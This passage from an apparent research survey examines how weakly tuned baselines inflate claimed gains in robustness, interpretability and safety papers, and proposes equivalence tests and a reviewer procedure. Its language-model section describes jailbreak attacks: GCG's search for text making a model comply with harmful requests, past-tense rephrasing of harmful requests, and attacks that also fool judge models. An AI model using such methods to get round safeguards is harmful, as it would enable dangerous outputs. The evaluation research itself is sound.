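The claim that random versions "match" trained ones is too broad. One trained SAE's reconstructions explained 85% of the variance, compared with 58% with a random decoder and 60% with a random encoder. Only the third version came close, at 79%, and it is not very random, because a direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6 at right angles to that starting point. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

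Better SAEs could still change the outcome, but when Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, they found only a slight upward trend in probing performance, which was not statistically significant. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) suggests that SAEs struggle partly because they compute every feature in a single pass through an encoder. Sparse coding, an older technique, instead searches for the best combination of features for each input separately. In a toy example, sparse coding recovered familiar concepts in a new combination, while SAEs failed even when their training included the correct feature values. Linear probes can also fail on new combinations if there are more concepts than activations, so logistic regression is not a safe default in that setting.

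## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Sparse autoencoder probes had only a slight advantage, which they lost. Metric learning papers had claimed a much larger gain, double the accuracy of an older loss, but that loss later matched all its successors on bird photographs. The table compares these two cases with the other six and gives the simple method for each in parentheses.

| Case | Claimed gain | What was unequal | Tuned baseline against best rival | What survived |
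|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (PGD training) | 9.6 points of robust accuracy for TRADES | Stopping point, weight decay | 43.2% robust error against 43.4% | 1.6 points under a stronger attack |
| Certified training (interval bounds) | 0.5 points on MNIST at radius 0.3; 10.4 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | Settings, code, verification limits | 93.8% against 94.0%; 56.0% against 64.4% | Almost nothing at large radii; 8.4 points at 2/255 |
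| Domain generalization (ERM) | Higher accuracy on new domains, with no common figure | Network, rule for choosing settings | 67.0% against 67.2% | Under 1 point; more for later weight averaging |
| Open-set recognition (MSP) | 14.0 points of AUROC | Training length, copied scores | 92.8% against 94.5% | 1.7 points; none over the maximum logit |
| Error detection in image classifiers (softmax confidence) | Higher AUROC | Metric, range of test conditions | No rival better across all conditions | Gains on single tests |
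| Detection of false answers (answer length) | AUROC around 80% for elaborate detectors | Labels based on word overlap | 64.5% against 71.2% on one model | 2 to 8 points for semantic entropy |
| Metric learning (contrastive loss) | Over 100%, relative | Pairs per batch, network, margin | 68.1% against 67.7% on birds | 3.7 points on cars, 3.1 on products |
| Sparse autoencoder probes (logistic regression) | Slight, on one dataset | Choice of tokens | No average benefit from adding SAE probes | Some use in finding wrong labels |

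Answer length is the exception in the table, since it has no settings to tune. Better labels changed the result there.

### Where the lost gains came from

PGD training did worse because it ran too long, and the published MSP scores were worse because the classifiers behind them weren't trained for long enough.

Such results then spread because many papers in both open-set recognition and metric learning copied their baseline scores from a single earlier study. If ten papers report a large gain over the same copied score, all ten gains depend on one measurement of the baseline.

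Other researchers changed a setting along with the method. In adversarial training it was the weight decay, and in metric learning the pretrained network.

Selecting models on test data distorts a comparison if one method gains more from it than the other. IRM gained more in this way when researchers chose Colored MNIST networks by their accuracy on the target domain.

Tuning a baseline cannot correct a misleading metric or label. AUROC made ConfidNet look better than softmax confidence with dropout, and labels based on word overlap favoured detectors that respond to long answers.

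### Gains that vanished and gains that depend on conditions

Almost none of the claimed gain in open-set recognition remained, and neither the eight domain generalization methods nor the SAE probes had a reliable advantage. TRADES kept about a sixth of its lead.

In other cases, how much of the gain remained depended on the perturbation radius or the dataset. Certified training methods kept most of their lead over interval bounds at small radii but lost most of it at large ones. Group DRO clearly beat data balancing only on MultiNLI. Newer metric learning losses beat the contrastive loss on the car and product datasets but not on the bird dataset.

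Averages hide such differences. In the certified training benchmark, 84% of the average published gap across the five combinations of dataset and radius remained after tuning. But nearly all of that average comes from two small-radius settings, and on MNIST at radius 0.3 only 29% of the gap remained.

### Why a tie needs its own test

The reassessments deserve as much suspicion as the papers they corrected. If the difference between two methods is not statistically significant, that does not show they are equal. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, the methods may hardly differ, or they may differ by an amount that the experiment was too small or too noisy to detect.

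*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) gives an example from out-of-distribution detection. Researchers had trained one kind of network in two ways, with two runs each, and the average AUROCs were 70.2% and 70.8%. The 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.2 to +4.3 points. The data are therefore compatible with no difference, but also with a gain or loss of 3 points, which is larger than many of the disputed gains.

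An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The usual version, called two one-sided tests, works as follows:

1. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses a margin δ. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, bases it on the smallest effect that would be of interest.
2. One test tries to reject the hypothesis that the new method is better by δ or more.
3. Another tries to reject the hypothesis that it is worse by δ or more.
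4. The researcher declares the methods equivalent only if both tests succeed, usually at the 5% level.

This amounts to checking whether the whole 90% interval lies between −δ and δ, or in symbols

|d| + t · SE < δ

where d is the observed difference, SE is its standard error, and t is a factor that grows when there are few runs. In the example δ was 1 point, so the test fails by a wide margin. It had little chance of succeeding. Knopov and Shvai estimate that, with two runs per method, even identical methods would pass only about 3% of the time.

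They also derive the number of runs per method needed for an 80% chance of passing if the methods are truly equal:

n ≥ 2s² · (1.64 + 1.28)² / δ²

Here s is the standard deviation between runs, about 0.8 points in the example. The formula gives 11 runs, and a correction for small samples raises this to 12. Halving the margin to half a point raises the number to 45. These figures are rough because four runs are far too few to estimate s well. Ten matched pairs of runs were enough for Knopov and Shvai to show that two training algorithms were equivalent within 1 point of accuracy on a small CIFAR-10 classifier. When they used only two of the ten pairs, the test almost never showed equivalence.

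Some of the ties in the table do well by this standard. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the three-seed results of Mao and colleagues give a 90% interval from −0.10 to +0.26 points for TAPS's lead over interval bounds, which excludes the 0.52-point gain in the published results. Two methods can also differ significantly yet be equivalent in practice. In the benchmark of fast adversarial training, averaged PGD training beat the fast method LIET on CIFAR-10 by 0.5 points, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.76. The interval excludes zero, but anyone who considers a one-point difference negligible can treat the two as equal.

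The reassessments did not fix margins in advance, and choosing one afterwards invites abuse. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids this choice by reporting the smallest margin at which its data would pass the test. The smallest passing margin would be 0.26 points for the MNIST comparison and 4.3 for the AUROC example.

This objection applies most strongly to the tie between PGD training and TRADES, because Rice and colleagues compared single runs, which give no interval. It applies less to the SAE comparison, which covers 113 datasets that can each serve as one observation in an equivalence test. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) describes a test of this kind for linear and nonlinear probes, with ten language models as the observations and a margin of 0.03 in correlation.

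### What has to vary between runs

Repeated runs can still understate uncertainty if too little varies between them. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) studied five tasks, including image classification and sentiment analysis. It varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 repetitions for most sources and 20 for complete hyperparameter searches.

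The split of the data into training and test examples caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights, as researchers usually do, generally caused less than half as much. Repeating the hyperparameter search caused about as much variance as changing the initial weights. The total variation was about as large as the typical improvement from one published record to the next.

Running the search once and reusing its settings saves a lot of computation, but all the runs then share whatever luck the search had. If V is the variance of one run and ρ the correlation between runs, the average of k runs has variance

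V/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρ · V

If the correlation between runs is ρ = 0.5, the average of ten runs has a variance of 0.55V, where V is the variance of a single run. With ten independent runs it would be 0.1V. More runs can't reduce the variance below 0.5V, which two independent runs would achieve. Bouthillier and colleagues found that varying only the initial weights did no better than two independent runs on any of their tasks. Varying everything except the hyperparameter search did much better and took no more compute. A hundred such runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when each run had a new search.

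The metric learning comparison trained each method ten times but reused one search and one set of test classes, so its narrow intervals should be read with some caution. DomainBed had only three repetitions, but each used new configurations, seeds and data splits.

A reassessment can also miss a real gain. Bouthillier and colleagues simulated a reader who accepts a new method only if it wins by about as much as a typical published improvement. With one run per method, this reader missed about 75% of the meaningful improvements and accepted about 10% of the worthless ones. Averaging 50 runs with the same threshold cut false acceptances to under 5% but raised misses to about 90%.

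One proposed test measures the share of runs in which the new method beats the baseline on the same data split. The reader accepts the improvement if the confidence interval for that share lies entirely above 50% and extends beyond 75%. This rule missed about 30% of meaningful improvements and accepted about 5% of worthless ones.

### Shared settings, search spaces and small datasets

Giving every method the same settings can handicap a method that needs different ones. Batches of 32 images hurt FastAP in metric learning, and short training on DomainNet probably hurt some domain generalization methods more than ERM. Rice and colleagues tested TRADES under the ℓ2 limit with attack settings chosen for PGD training, and the SAE study used only the layer where the raw-activation probes did best.

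Tuning each method separately helps only if the search covers the values that method needs. Mao and colleagues' search for certified training left out the small boxes that SABR needed, and some metric learning comparisons left out the separate learning rate that ArcFace needs. The goal of the search also matters, because two groups that search equally hard for different goals could choose different networks for the same method. Kaulen and colleagues note that Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy alone, while MTL-IBP was originally tuned for the sum of clean and certified accuracy. Most papers on certified training do not disclose their tuning goal.

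Some reassessments tried several versions of the baseline. They tested softmax confidence with and without dropout, and the best length statistic for detecting false answers differed between two models. Taking the better score each time repeats, on a smaller scale, the mistake of trying more configurations of a new method than of its baseline. The open-set result is less vulnerable to this problem because the maximum logit beat the MSP on all six tests, and a user could adopt it for all of them.

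Dataset size is a more serious limitation for the image studies. Most of the evidence on adversarial and certified training comes from small images from ten classes. The MSP nearly tied with specialised methods on small open-set tests, yet it was among the weaker detectors on ImageNet. In metric learning, the contrastive loss overtook ArcFace on product photographs once researchers used larger batches and a newer network. In the two language model cases, the limitation is model size, because the main experiments used models of about 9 billion parameters or fewer, and much larger models may behave differently.

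### What a tie leaves open

When two methods are equally accurate, the simpler one is usually the better choice because it takes less compute to run and has fewer parts that can fail unnoticed. The maximum logit, for instance, requires no special training. But two methods with equal scores may still fail on different inputs.

Two classifiers that each get 900 of 1,000 images right may fail on the same 100 images or on two separate sets of 100. If the sets are separate, one classifier is right whenever the other is wrong, so a user who runs both can catch every error by checking each disagreement, but would lose that check by discarding either one.

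Overlap also affects how firmly the data establish the tie. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), a comparison of two classifiers for images of gastrointestinal disease, uses this standard error for the difference in accuracy:

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here n is the number of images, and b and c are the numbers of images that only one classifier or only the other gets right. If b and c are both 10 in the example above, the 90% interval is ±0.7 points. If both are 100, it widens to ±2.3 points, although the accuracies are the same.

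Mao and colleagues compared which MNIST test images six certified training methods could certify at radius 0.3. None of the methods certified 452 of the 10,000 images, and all six certified 9,180. If failures were independent, the expected counts would be 0 and 6,816, so the methods share most of their failures. The other 368 images were certified by some methods but not others, although the best and worst methods differ by only 31 in the total number of images they certified.

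The methods' benchmark ranking by certified accuracy also did not correlate strongly with how well they kept their ordinary accuracy on digits corrupted in 15 other ways, such as by stripes or altered brightness.

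## Why weak baselines recur in safety-motivated papers

Researchers can use a weak baseline without meaning to mislead anyone. Some causes affect all of machine learning, but others are stronger in robustness and safety research, where a fair comparison is harder to define and takes more resources to run. That doesn't mean safety papers have weak baselines more often than other papers, and no published audit seems to have compared the two.

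### Incentives throughout machine learning

The paper that introduces a method is usually the main source of evidence for it, and its authors run the baseline themselves. Dahl and colleagues call this a conflict of interest and argue that it does harm even when everyone acts in good faith. Authors may pick a type of learning-rate schedule because it works well with their new training algorithm, without knowing whether it suits the old one. Or they may choose tasks where overfitting is the main danger, then regularize the baseline too little.

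They add that the least careful experiments take the least effort and tend to produce the most impressive results. Publication can then strongly favour careless work. Suppose 100 groups each test a new method that is no better than the baseline, and scores vary across configurations with a standard deviation of 1 point, as in the earlier worked example. Every group gives its new method 20 trials. Half the groups also give the baseline 20 trials, and the other half run it once. If conferences accept only papers that report gains of at least 1 point, about 39 of the 50 careless groups get published, but only about 4 of the 50 careful ones. About nine in ten published papers then have a weak baseline.

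Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) write in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that peer review rewards novelty, which adds to the problem by giving authors a reason to credit a gain to a new design when it came from tuning. They cite a study by Melis and colleagues, which found that better tuning explained published improvements that earlier papers had attributed to new network architectures. When the networks were compared on equal terms, the LSTM, a design that had hardly changed since 1997, performed best.

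Lipton and Steinhardt also suspect that strong results make reviewers forgive weak arguments. They add that a reviewer who rejects a flawed paper has no guarantee that anyone will fix it before the next conference, and that experienced reviewers are scarce because the field has grown so fast. They label these explanations as speculation and don't test them. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) suggests that competition may lead researchers to publish only their best run.

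Some baselines are weak because the authors overlooked a better one. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) examines papers written by AI agents and finds that many compare mainly with older or easier methods. One paper on data cleaning closely resembled an existing method, ShapleyPipe, but neither cited nor tested against it. The agents had no careers to advance, so ambition can't fully explain the weak baselines, though the agents may have learned the habit from papers written by people.

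Weak baselines are also common in fields unrelated to safety. Lipton and Steinhardt mention a 2009 study of information retrieval, where papers kept comparing new methods with the same weak baselines and reported a long series of improvements that did not accumulate. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) found a similar problem in work on the equations of fluid flow, where researchers made it worse by underreporting negative results. *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (2026) audits papers that use machine learning to design the shapes of mechanical parts. Of 28 claims that a new method was faster, 8 (29%, 95% confidence interval 13% to 49%) compared it with a conventional solver at unequal solution quality. No claim failed the audit's test for an inefficient solver, but the articles often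 included too little detail to judge the solver's efficiency.

### Attacks, judges and small test sets

Researchers who propose a defence choose the attack used to test it as well as the baseline. The less effort they put into the attack, the better their defence looks. A good attack often has to be adapted to the defence, which takes skilled work, and the researchers have little to gain from doing it well.

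Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that other researchers' adaptive attacks eventually broke more than 50 published defences for image classifiers. They doubt that this will happen again with language models. Even the smallest models in the usual robustness benchmarks have more than 7 billion parameters, and current attacks are inefficient, so many researchers lack the resources or the incentive to check other people's defences. Model size, inefficient attacks and the large number of settings also make it hard to tune a baseline reliably.

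Success is also harder to define for language models than for image classifiers, where researchers fixed a perturbation radius and counted misclassified images. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that nobody has an equally precise definition of a harmful answer. Researchers therefore use a second language model to judge the answers. Many judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. An attack may also fool the judge along with the model, so that a harmful answer passes as safe. And if a defence filters answers with the same judge that later scores them, it automatically gets a perfect score.

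Companies may also update their models without notice. A researcher who wants to rerun last year's baseline may then be unable to find the model it was tested on, and has to copy the old score or leave the baseline out.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, measured how much seemingly minor choices affect an attack's success rate. They tested GCG, which uses gradients to search for text that makes a model comply with a harmful request, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They varied details such as the conversation format, the numerical precision and which characters the attack could use. The attack succeeded on 71% to 85% of requests in reasonable setups that kept the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's message), and on 47% without it. Two careful groups could thus get results 14 points apart for the same attack on the same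 model, and a paper that copied the lower figure as its baseline could report a large gain for an attack that was no better.

GCG is also usually left untuned as a baseline. Researchers proposing newer attacks tend to run it with its default settings, whose large number of search steps makes it look slow and compute-intensive. Beyer and colleagues found that it could achieve substantial success rates with far fewer steps. Any claim that a new attack is more efficient than GCG therefore depends on how many steps GCG was run for.

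The test sets are too small to reliably detect modest differences. Common collections contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and some papers use only 40 or 50, often with no explanation of how they were chosen. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. For the difference between two attacks with success rates near 50%, each tested on its own 150 requests, the interval is about ±11 points. Narrowing it to ±5 points would take nearly 770 requests per attack. Testing both attacks on the same requests narrows the interval if the attacks tend to succeed on the same ones.

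The choice of judge adds an error that larger samples can't remove. Beyer and colleagues had two widely used judge models score more than 5 million answers. The success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models, so changing the judge could favour one method over another.

### Whether safety papers do worse

These difficulties make a higher rate of weak baselines in safety research plausible, but existing audits don't measure that rate. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls, such as test data leaking into training. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained.

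Some of the 72 papers study the safety of language models, while others use language models for tasks such as finding bugs. The average rate of pitfalls was highest in papers on detecting and repairing vulnerabilities, at 23% to 28%, and lowest in papers on secure code generation and fuzzing (testing software with random inputs), at 15% to 18%. Papers on the safety of generative AI fell in between. Baseline tuning is not one of the nine pitfalls, and the review includes no general machine learning papers.

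Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers for independent verification. None cited a replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the share of papers citing such checks extends to 27.8%. Navaie coded the papers alone and had no comparison group, though a larger study with a second coder is under way. The measure is also harsh, because a new paper can rarely cite a replication of its own result. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations.

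*Frontier Lag* (2026) describes two larger audits, but one compares claims about AI safety with the evidence behind them, and the other examines whether 445 language model benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. *NIPS* (2018), a review of general machine learning papers, did look at baselines and found that 91% of the papers did not report how well an uninformed guess would do. Its reviewers often disagreed about whether a paper had included a representative baseline, which shows how difficult it would be to compare two fields.

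The claim that safety papers have weaker baselines is therefore conjecture. The eight cases compared above cannot support it either, because someone had already chosen to reassess them. The 50 broken defences may mean that robustness researchers make more mistakes, or that they check each other's work more often. A proper test would draw safety papers and other papers at random from the same conferences and years, and have coders apply one checklist to both. If 30% of ordinary papers and 50% of safety papers had weak baselines, about 90 papers of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

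### What the proposed remedies can fix

**Shared code** removes accidental differences in data, networks and attacks. It worked well for DomainBed and RobustBench, but it doesn't guarantee good tuning, as the missed settings in the certified training benchmark showed. It also helps only if researchers use it, and Beyer and colleagues report that many avoid the existing libraries for attacks on language models because they find them inflexible, unreliable and too complex. Universities give little credit for maintaining such software, so its developers often can't promise to keep it working.

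A competition goes further, because it gives each method an advocate who wants it to do well. Dahl and colleagues designed AlgoPerf, a competition for training algorithms. Entrants submit their own algorithm and must either tune it within a fixed number of trials or have it tune itself. The same algorithm has to work on eight tasks, and the organisers also use altered versions to penalise methods that fit only the standard ones. This puts the burden of proof on a method's inventors instead of on whoever later tries to reproduce it.

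Stating a tuning budget takes little effort, since authors only have to write down what they did. But the number of trials means little without the search ranges. In the earlier comparison of a narrow and a broad range for AdamW, the narrow range gave better results on all eight tasks.

Held-out selection matters as much for prompts as for learning rates. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, warn that if researchers reuse benchmark questions while searching for a good prompt, the chosen prompt's score may not predict its performance on new questions. The obvious remedy is to keep some questions out of the search, but this is harder with language models because their training data may already contain those questions, and developers rarely publish the data.

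**Several seeds** are useful only after tuning, as the Muon example showed.

Reporting the whole trade-off curve prevents researchers from showing only the point where their method looks best. For attacks, Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing methods at equal compute or at equal success rates. For defences, they want researchers to report how often the model refuses harmless requests alongside how often it complies with harmful ones, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look perfectly safe. Testing for needless refusals takes only one answer per request, so even groups with little compute can use large samples.

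Using the simplest method as a control would have exposed several of the failures in this field, such as the answers revealed in HaluEval's prompts. Authors may object that they cannot know which simple method is strongest. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) explores one possible solution, having software build the control, using data and code from 41 published studies.

Reviewers would probably achieve the most by insisting on a tuned simple control, because it tests the claimed gain itself. The other remedies mainly make the comparison easier to trust or repeat.

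### A procedure for reviewers

A reviewer, or an author who wants to anticipate one, could check a claimed gain in six steps:

1. Check that the paper includes the simplest method for the task, and that the authors ran it themselves on the same data and with the same network.
2. Compare the two searches. Look at the number of trials, the ranges, the training length and the data used for selection. If the baseline's best value lies at the edge of its range, the search was probably too narrow.
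3. Tune the baseline with 20 random trials on the smallest dataset for which the paper claims a gain. Save checkpoints during each run, and choose both the settings and the checkpoint on validation data.
4. Train the tuned baseline and the new method five times each with new seeds, and score them once on the test set.
5. If the method is a defence, repeat the scoring with a strong standard attack and with one adapted to the defence. If a language model judges the answers, check about 100 of its verdicts by hand.
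6. Compare the remaining gap with the claimed one, and report its confidence interval.

The first two steps take no computing. The third and fourth take 30 training runs. In the benchmark by Pan and Yao, PGD training took 116 minutes per run on CIFAR-10, so 30 runs would take 58 hours on a similar machine if the new method is no slower. Few reviewers would do these runs themselves, but they can request them. Even five trials for the baseline would remove most of an illusory gain like the one in the earlier worked example.

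Five seeds are enough to confirm large gains but not always small ones. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the 95% interval for the difference between two methods is about ±0.3 points. If the standard deviation is 0.8 points, as in the earlier out-of-distribution example, the interval is about ±1.2 points.

Attacks on language models need a version of the third step that uses less compute. With its default settings, GCG runs the model 256,000 times for each request, or 38.4 million times for 150 requests. Trying 20 configurations on 20 separate requests, with a tenth of the usual steps, would take another 10.2 million runs, about 27% more. This works only if the configurations that do best in short searches also do best in long ones, which the researcher can check by running the top two or three at full length.

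### Rich groups and early ideas

Strict tuning rules could favour groups that can afford many trials. They could also delay or suppress original ideas, which often look unpromising before anyone has refined them. Lipton and Steinhardt take this concern seriously and mention the 2012 paper that made neural networks the leading method for classifying ImageNet photographs. It combined several techniques without testing them separately, and some later turned out to be unnecessary. But its results were so strong and its experiments so expensive that waiting for complete tests might not have been worthwhile. Lipton and Steinhardt reply that most of what they ask for takes only a few extra days, and that authors should set their rules aside if an idea cannot be shared any other way.

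A fair comparison also depends more on equal tuning budgets than on large ones. A group that can run five trials of its new method can usually run five of a simpler baseline. In the worked example, a worthless method then has an expected gain of zero, just as it does with 20 trials each. The result applies only to that budget, since some methods need more tuning than others, but it is still what a user with little compute needs to know.

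An early idea doesn't have to outperform existing methods. Rando and colleagues distinguish papers that expose a real vulnerability from those that try to advance scientific understanding, and want authors to say which they are writing. Someone who shows that a deployed model will give dangerous instructions needs no tuned baseline, because one convincing example is enough. The rules about baselines should apply when authors claim their method is better than another.

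Researchers with little compute can also use tests that need less of it. Beyer and colleagues cite work in which 100 carefully chosen questions gave a reliable estimate of language models' scores on MMLU, a knowledge test with more than 15,000 questions. They also acknowledge that 50 requests were enough to show convincingly that attacks adapted to each model succeed very often, because the effect was large. In certified training, cutting the time limit for verification to a tenth hardly changed the trade-off curves on CIFAR-10.

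Schwinn and colleagues propose simplifying the task. A developer could train a model to hide a key unless the prompt contains a secret trigger, and researchers could then compare attacks by whether they extract the key. They would not need a judge model, and they would know in advance that a successful attack exists. Schwinn and colleagues concede that progress on such a task may not carry over to real systems. People have broken many leading models by putting a harmful request in the past tense, a weakness that automatic attacks had not revealed.

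However, small tests do not always rank methods in the same order as large ones. Dahl and colleagues warn that conclusions from small tasks may not hold for larger ones, and the open-set case supports this. Small tests are safer for choosing the settings of a single method, because a mistake there lowers performance somewhat but does not by itself decide which method wins. Researchers can search for settings with small models or few examples, then compare the tuned methods at the scale for which they claim the gain.

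Small, inconsistent tests can also create more work for the field than they save. Beyer and colleagues point out that if each paper selects its own 50 requests, the next group has to rerun every earlier method on its own selection before it can compare them. If everyone used the same fixed small subset, each experiment would still take little work, and later groups wouldn't have to repeat the earlier ones.
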